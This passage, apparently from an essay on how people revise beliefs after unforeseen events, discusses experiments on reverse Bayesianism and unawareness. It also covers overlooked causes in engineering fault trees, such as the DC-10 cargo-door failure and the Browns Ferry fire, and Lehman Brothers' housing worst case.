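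Araujo and Piermont (2023), in *Unawareness and risk taking*, created gaps in participants' awareness without hiding anything. They set a task whose solutions were hard to find but easy to verify once seen. More exposure to such gaps did not by itself affect risk taking. But in the treatments with more unawareness, people were more cautious when the experimenters presented the risky choice in the same context as the task than when they presented it neutrally. This suggests a surprise may make people wary of similar situations without changing their general attitude to risk.

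### From urns to the outside world

The experiments on reverse Bayesianism tested the rule in cases where it is hardest to dispute. In the first experiment, participants saw new balls join the old ones, and the experimenters told them that none of the new balls carried an old prize, so the ratio of 80s to 190s could not have changed. In the second, drawing a green marble gave no information about whether the urn held more red marbles than blue ones. Keeping the ratio was the correct use of the information, and it is useful to know that people can do this. But these experiments did not include a case like the surprise party, where a new possibility changes the relative credibility of the old ones.

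The new outcomes were also easy to understand. Someone who sees a ball marked 375 or a green marble can immediately add it to a list of prizes or colors. Becker and colleagues suggest testing more complex surprises, where it is less clear how the new outcome fits with what people already believe.

*Revising beliefs in light of unforeseen events* (Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues, 2025) reports a later study of one kind of harder case. People again kept their old ratios when the new situation contained parts of the old one. If a change of regime was possible, however, they eventually replaced their model of the old situation with a completely different one. This fits the distinction between adding an outcome to a model and abandoning the model.

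The fault-tree experiments are closer to practical risk analysis, since engineers use such trees to assess real systems. Slovic and colleagues give examples of causes that experts overlooked. The designers of the DC-10 airliner did not realize that losing pressure in the cargo compartment would destroy vital controls. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, one fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their electrical cables ran close together. These cases do not show how often experts miss a cause, because Slovic and colleagues chose them as examples of failure. In the experiments, researchers could use the full tree for comparison, but engineers have no such standard for a new system.

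After a surprise, people outside the laboratory also have to work out how much of the old situation remains. Becker and colleagues mention that in 2005 the investment bank Lehman Brothers' worst case for the housing market was a 5% fall in prices over three years, followed by a recovery. When the market did far worse, nobody could assure investors that everything else was unchanged, as the experimenters had assured their participants about the rest of the urn.
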